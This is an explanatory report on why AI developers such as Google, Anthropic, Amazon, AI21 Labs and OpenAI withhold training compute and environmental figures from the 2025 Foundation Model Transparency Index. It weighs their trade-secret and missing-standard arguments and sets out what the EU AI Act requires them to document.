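| Developer | Total compute | Duration and internal allocation | Energy, carbon and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trade secrets, risk of reverse engineering | No reason | No standard method |
| Anthropic | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Amazon | No reason | No reason | No reason |
| AI21 Labs | No reason | No reason | Refers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes |

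In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google argues that competitors could combine a FLOP total with other facts about Gemini 2.5 to get an idea of its proprietary approach, and that "bad actors" could use the same figures for reverse engineering. Discussing compute that includes experiments, Google calls cumulative FLOPs "an increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks. This is an argument against regulating models by their FLOPs, but it doesn't justify withholding the number, which people also want for estimating cost and energy use.

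Google says it withholds energy and carbon figures because precise, consistent measurement across different AI systems is not yet technically feasible and no standard method exists. It gives a similar reason for water, and instead reports the total for all its data centres and offices, about 24 billion litres in 2023.

Eight of the nine compute answers in Stanford CRFM's 2025 *Anthropic Transparency Report* consist of the same sentence, which says the information is proprietary and Anthropic withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." The ninth names Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as partners but says the division of hardware between owners is confidential. The index team prepared the report, so the wording may not be Anthropic's own. However, Wan and colleagues attribute the repeated sentence to Anthropic and count it on 27 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic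 evidently supplied some of the report's text, since other answers refer to "our help center" and argue for a point the team had refused to award.

In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon acknowledges that it does not disclose the figures, without further explanation. AI21 Labs wrote only "Not Disclosed" for both compute totals, duration and internal allocation. For energy, carbon and water, it referred each time to sustainability programmes, which does not really explain the missing figures, since a cloud provider's carbon offsets don't prevent anyone from measuring electricity use. Stanford CRFM objected that the company had neither estimated the figures nor explained in enough detail what information it lacked.

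OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for omitting training compute, hardware and model size. The company plainly had the compute total, because the report plots performance against compute, scaled so that GPT-4's total equals 1. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason at the time. For o3 in 2025, Wan and colleagues record the company's answer on its compute provider as "No disclosure."

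### What competitors could learn from a compute total

Google's point about combining figures relies on the rule that training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third.

Llama 4 Scout's total training compute comes to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOPs. If Meta had published that total and the token count but kept the parameter count secret, a competitor could have divided the total by six times the token count to find that Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token.

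AI21 Labs made a similar calculation possible in 2024. Jurassic-2 had about 83 billion parameters if the FLOP total and token count that Stanford CRFM recorded for it describe the same training run and the model saw each token once.

But a competitor would learn much less from a FLOP total alone. The index's sample answer, 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, fits a model with 650 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens, which is close to the ratio of tokens to parameters that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended in 2022. It also fits a model with 200 billion parameters trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Google disclosed neither number for Gemini 2.5, so a competitor could not have calculated either one from the compute total. Google's objection is therefore a stronger reason not to answer all of the index's questions than not to answer this one.

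A competitor that knew all three quantities would still lack most of what it needed to copy a model. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion, but both use 17 billion for each token, so the competitor could not use the formula to work out either model's full size. It also would not learn which texts the developer chose, how the developer cleaned them or how often it repeated them. The formula fits newer training methods less well, too. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many attempts at a problem, and the formula counts only the compute used to train on tokens, not the compute used to generate those attempts.

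Competitors would still learn something valuable from a compute total. Google publishes Gemini's test results, so competitors could see roughly how much compute Google needed to reach them. A company that needed twice as much for the same results would know it was behind, though not why. A total that included experiments would also reveal the scale of Google's research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, mostly on work other than the final training runs of released models. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger for a total that includes experiments than for the final training run alone.

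Google has published part of what outsiders need to estimate Gemini 2.5's training compute another way. It reported training the model on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, which means at least 17,920 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would perform 10^25 FLOPs in about five weeks. Outsiders could calculate a rough minimum for the total if they knew the training time, but Google withheld it without giving a reason.

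The security argument is less convincing. Google does not explain how an attacker would use a FLOP total, which neither reveals the model's weights nor gives access to them. Google and Anthropic both earned a point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, information that is much more relevant to an attacker.

Anthropic claims that its water use figures are proprietary, as well as its FLOPs. A competitor could use energy figures to estimate chip-hours, and then make a rough estimate of total compute. Water figures are much less useful for this because the amount of water used per unit of electricity varies so much. IBM's rate was about 14 times Writer's. The competitive argument for withholding a rounded water figure is therefore weak.

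### Whether the lack of a standard prevents an estimate

Google's complaint about standards does not apply to compute itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. Developers need a shared method because engineers can count the same training run differently, for example by including or excluding calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The index's sample answer cites the forum's guidance. Google also endorsed the method in the answer where it declined to give its compute figure.

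Energy is less settled because the estimate depends on how fast the chips are assumed to run. The index's own example divides 5 × 10^25 FLOPs by 3.74 × 10^21 FLOPs per megawatt-hour and rounds the result to 1 × 10^4 MWh. This conversion factor assumes an A100 drawing 600 watts and running constantly at 624 trillion FLOPs per second, its peak for arithmetic that skips some of the zeros. At a more ordinary 125 trillion per second and the same power, the run would take about 67,000 MWh, five times the unrounded result. Two developers could use these different assumptions for identical runs and both earn the point.

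That supports Google's warning about ranking companies by energy use, but it doesn't show that Google was unable to make a rough estimate, which is all the indicator requires. Google owns the chips and the data centres. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google published training energy for several of its models, including 86 MWh for T5 and 179 MWh for Switch Transformer.

In August 2025, Google also published a method for measuring the energy its Gemini app uses to answer prompts. It put the median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and data-centre overhead. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. There was no standard method, so Google explained its own and published the result, and it could do the same for training.

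Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt does not show how much energy training used. David Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the study excludes training, covers only text prompts in the Gemini app and counts only water used on site. A billion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each would use 240 MWh, whether training the model had taken 5,000 MWh or 500,000. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would not reliably give their total energy either, because a median can be far below the average if a few prompts use a great deal. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies do not describe representative prompts, which makes their figures hard to compare.

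Mistral came closer to reporting the impact of training. In July 2025 it published a life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, using a method from the French standards body AFNOR. The study attributed 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water to training and up to 18 months of use. Because these figures combine training and use, readers can't work out the training energy. The index also scored a different model, Medium 3. But the study shows that a company could produce substantial environmental figures before the industry agreed on a method.

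Salesforce, a business-software company, separately publishes energy and carbon estimates for the pre-training, post-training and use of some of its models, including First Name Match and Account Match, which seem much narrower than Gemini. Still, these examples show that the lack of a standard is a poor reason to publish nothing about training, though it does justify caution in comparing companies.

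### What the index team infers

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies spending heavily on compute may see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold details. This is consistent with what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have said. Their second explanation, copyright lawsuits, mainly concerns training data, but it could extend to compute because anyone who knows a model's total FLOPs and parameter count can estimate how much text the developer used. For example, AI21 Labs states that the larger Jamba model uses 94 billion parameters per token, so outsiders could estimate its undisclosed token count if they knew its total compute. The company has not given this as its reason.

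The work of assembling answers may also discourage disclosure. The index team allowed four weeks for the 2025 reports, with up to two more on request, so that companies could collect information from different teams and approve its release. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy. Lack of time could explain a missing report or an incomplete answer, but it is unlikely to explain a deliberate refusal like Google's.

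Business customers may give developers a reason to disclose compute figures. Wan and colleagues argue that companies building products on a model take on some of its risks and so want more information about it. The four developers they classify as business-focused (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 58% on compute, against 11% for the other nine. But IBM and Writer account for nearly all of that difference, since AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 17%. The customer needs that Wan and colleagues describe also concern data, risks and safeguards more than FLOPs. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses.

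Wan and colleagues conclude from the range of scores that disclosure is largely a choice. IBM and Writer earned every compute point while facing many of the same commercial conditions as their competitors. Stanford HAI likewise attributes the pattern mainly to companies' own priorities. Company size does not seem to explain it. Excluding the compute provider point, established technology firms earned 19% of compute points and start-ups earned 21%.

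IBM and Writer may have had less to lose by publishing their compute figures than the developers that withheld theirs. IBM is a large company, but it reported figures for a model with 8 billion parameters, and neither company's final training run came near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Their example shows that a developer can collect and publish the numbers, but not that Google or OpenAI would lose as little by doing so.

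In July 2024 Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, well above the EU threshold, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. But Meta also released the weights, which revealed the parameter count anyway and left the company less to protect. A company that sells access to a closed model has more reason to worry about competitors, which makes its secrecy easier to understand, though withholding the figures is still a commercial choice.

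### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document training compute for regulators, but not to publish it. The documentation must also cover training time and energy consumption, which developers can estimate from the compute used if they do not know it. They must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will.

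The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not these compute or energy figures, and it obliges regulators to protect trade secrets. Regulators can therefore examine the figures without competitors seeing them. This answers much of Google's objection about competition, but it gives researchers, customers and journalists little access to the figures.

Models released under free and open-source licences are also exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. IBM, which has a perfect compute score, releases its flagship model, Granite, under such a licence, so it may have no duty to keep this documentation for Granite.

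Wan and colleagues list seven of the 13 developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer) as full signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. xAI signed part of it. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but does not require them to publish it. Wan and colleagues think the code arrived too late to affect the 2025 scores. Five of the seven full signatories earned at most one compute point each.

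The documentation duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but newer models have no grace period. The index team and the companies had chosen the 2025 flagships by May of that year, so the developers of models such as Claude 4 and o3 still had time in late 2026 to prepare their documentation.
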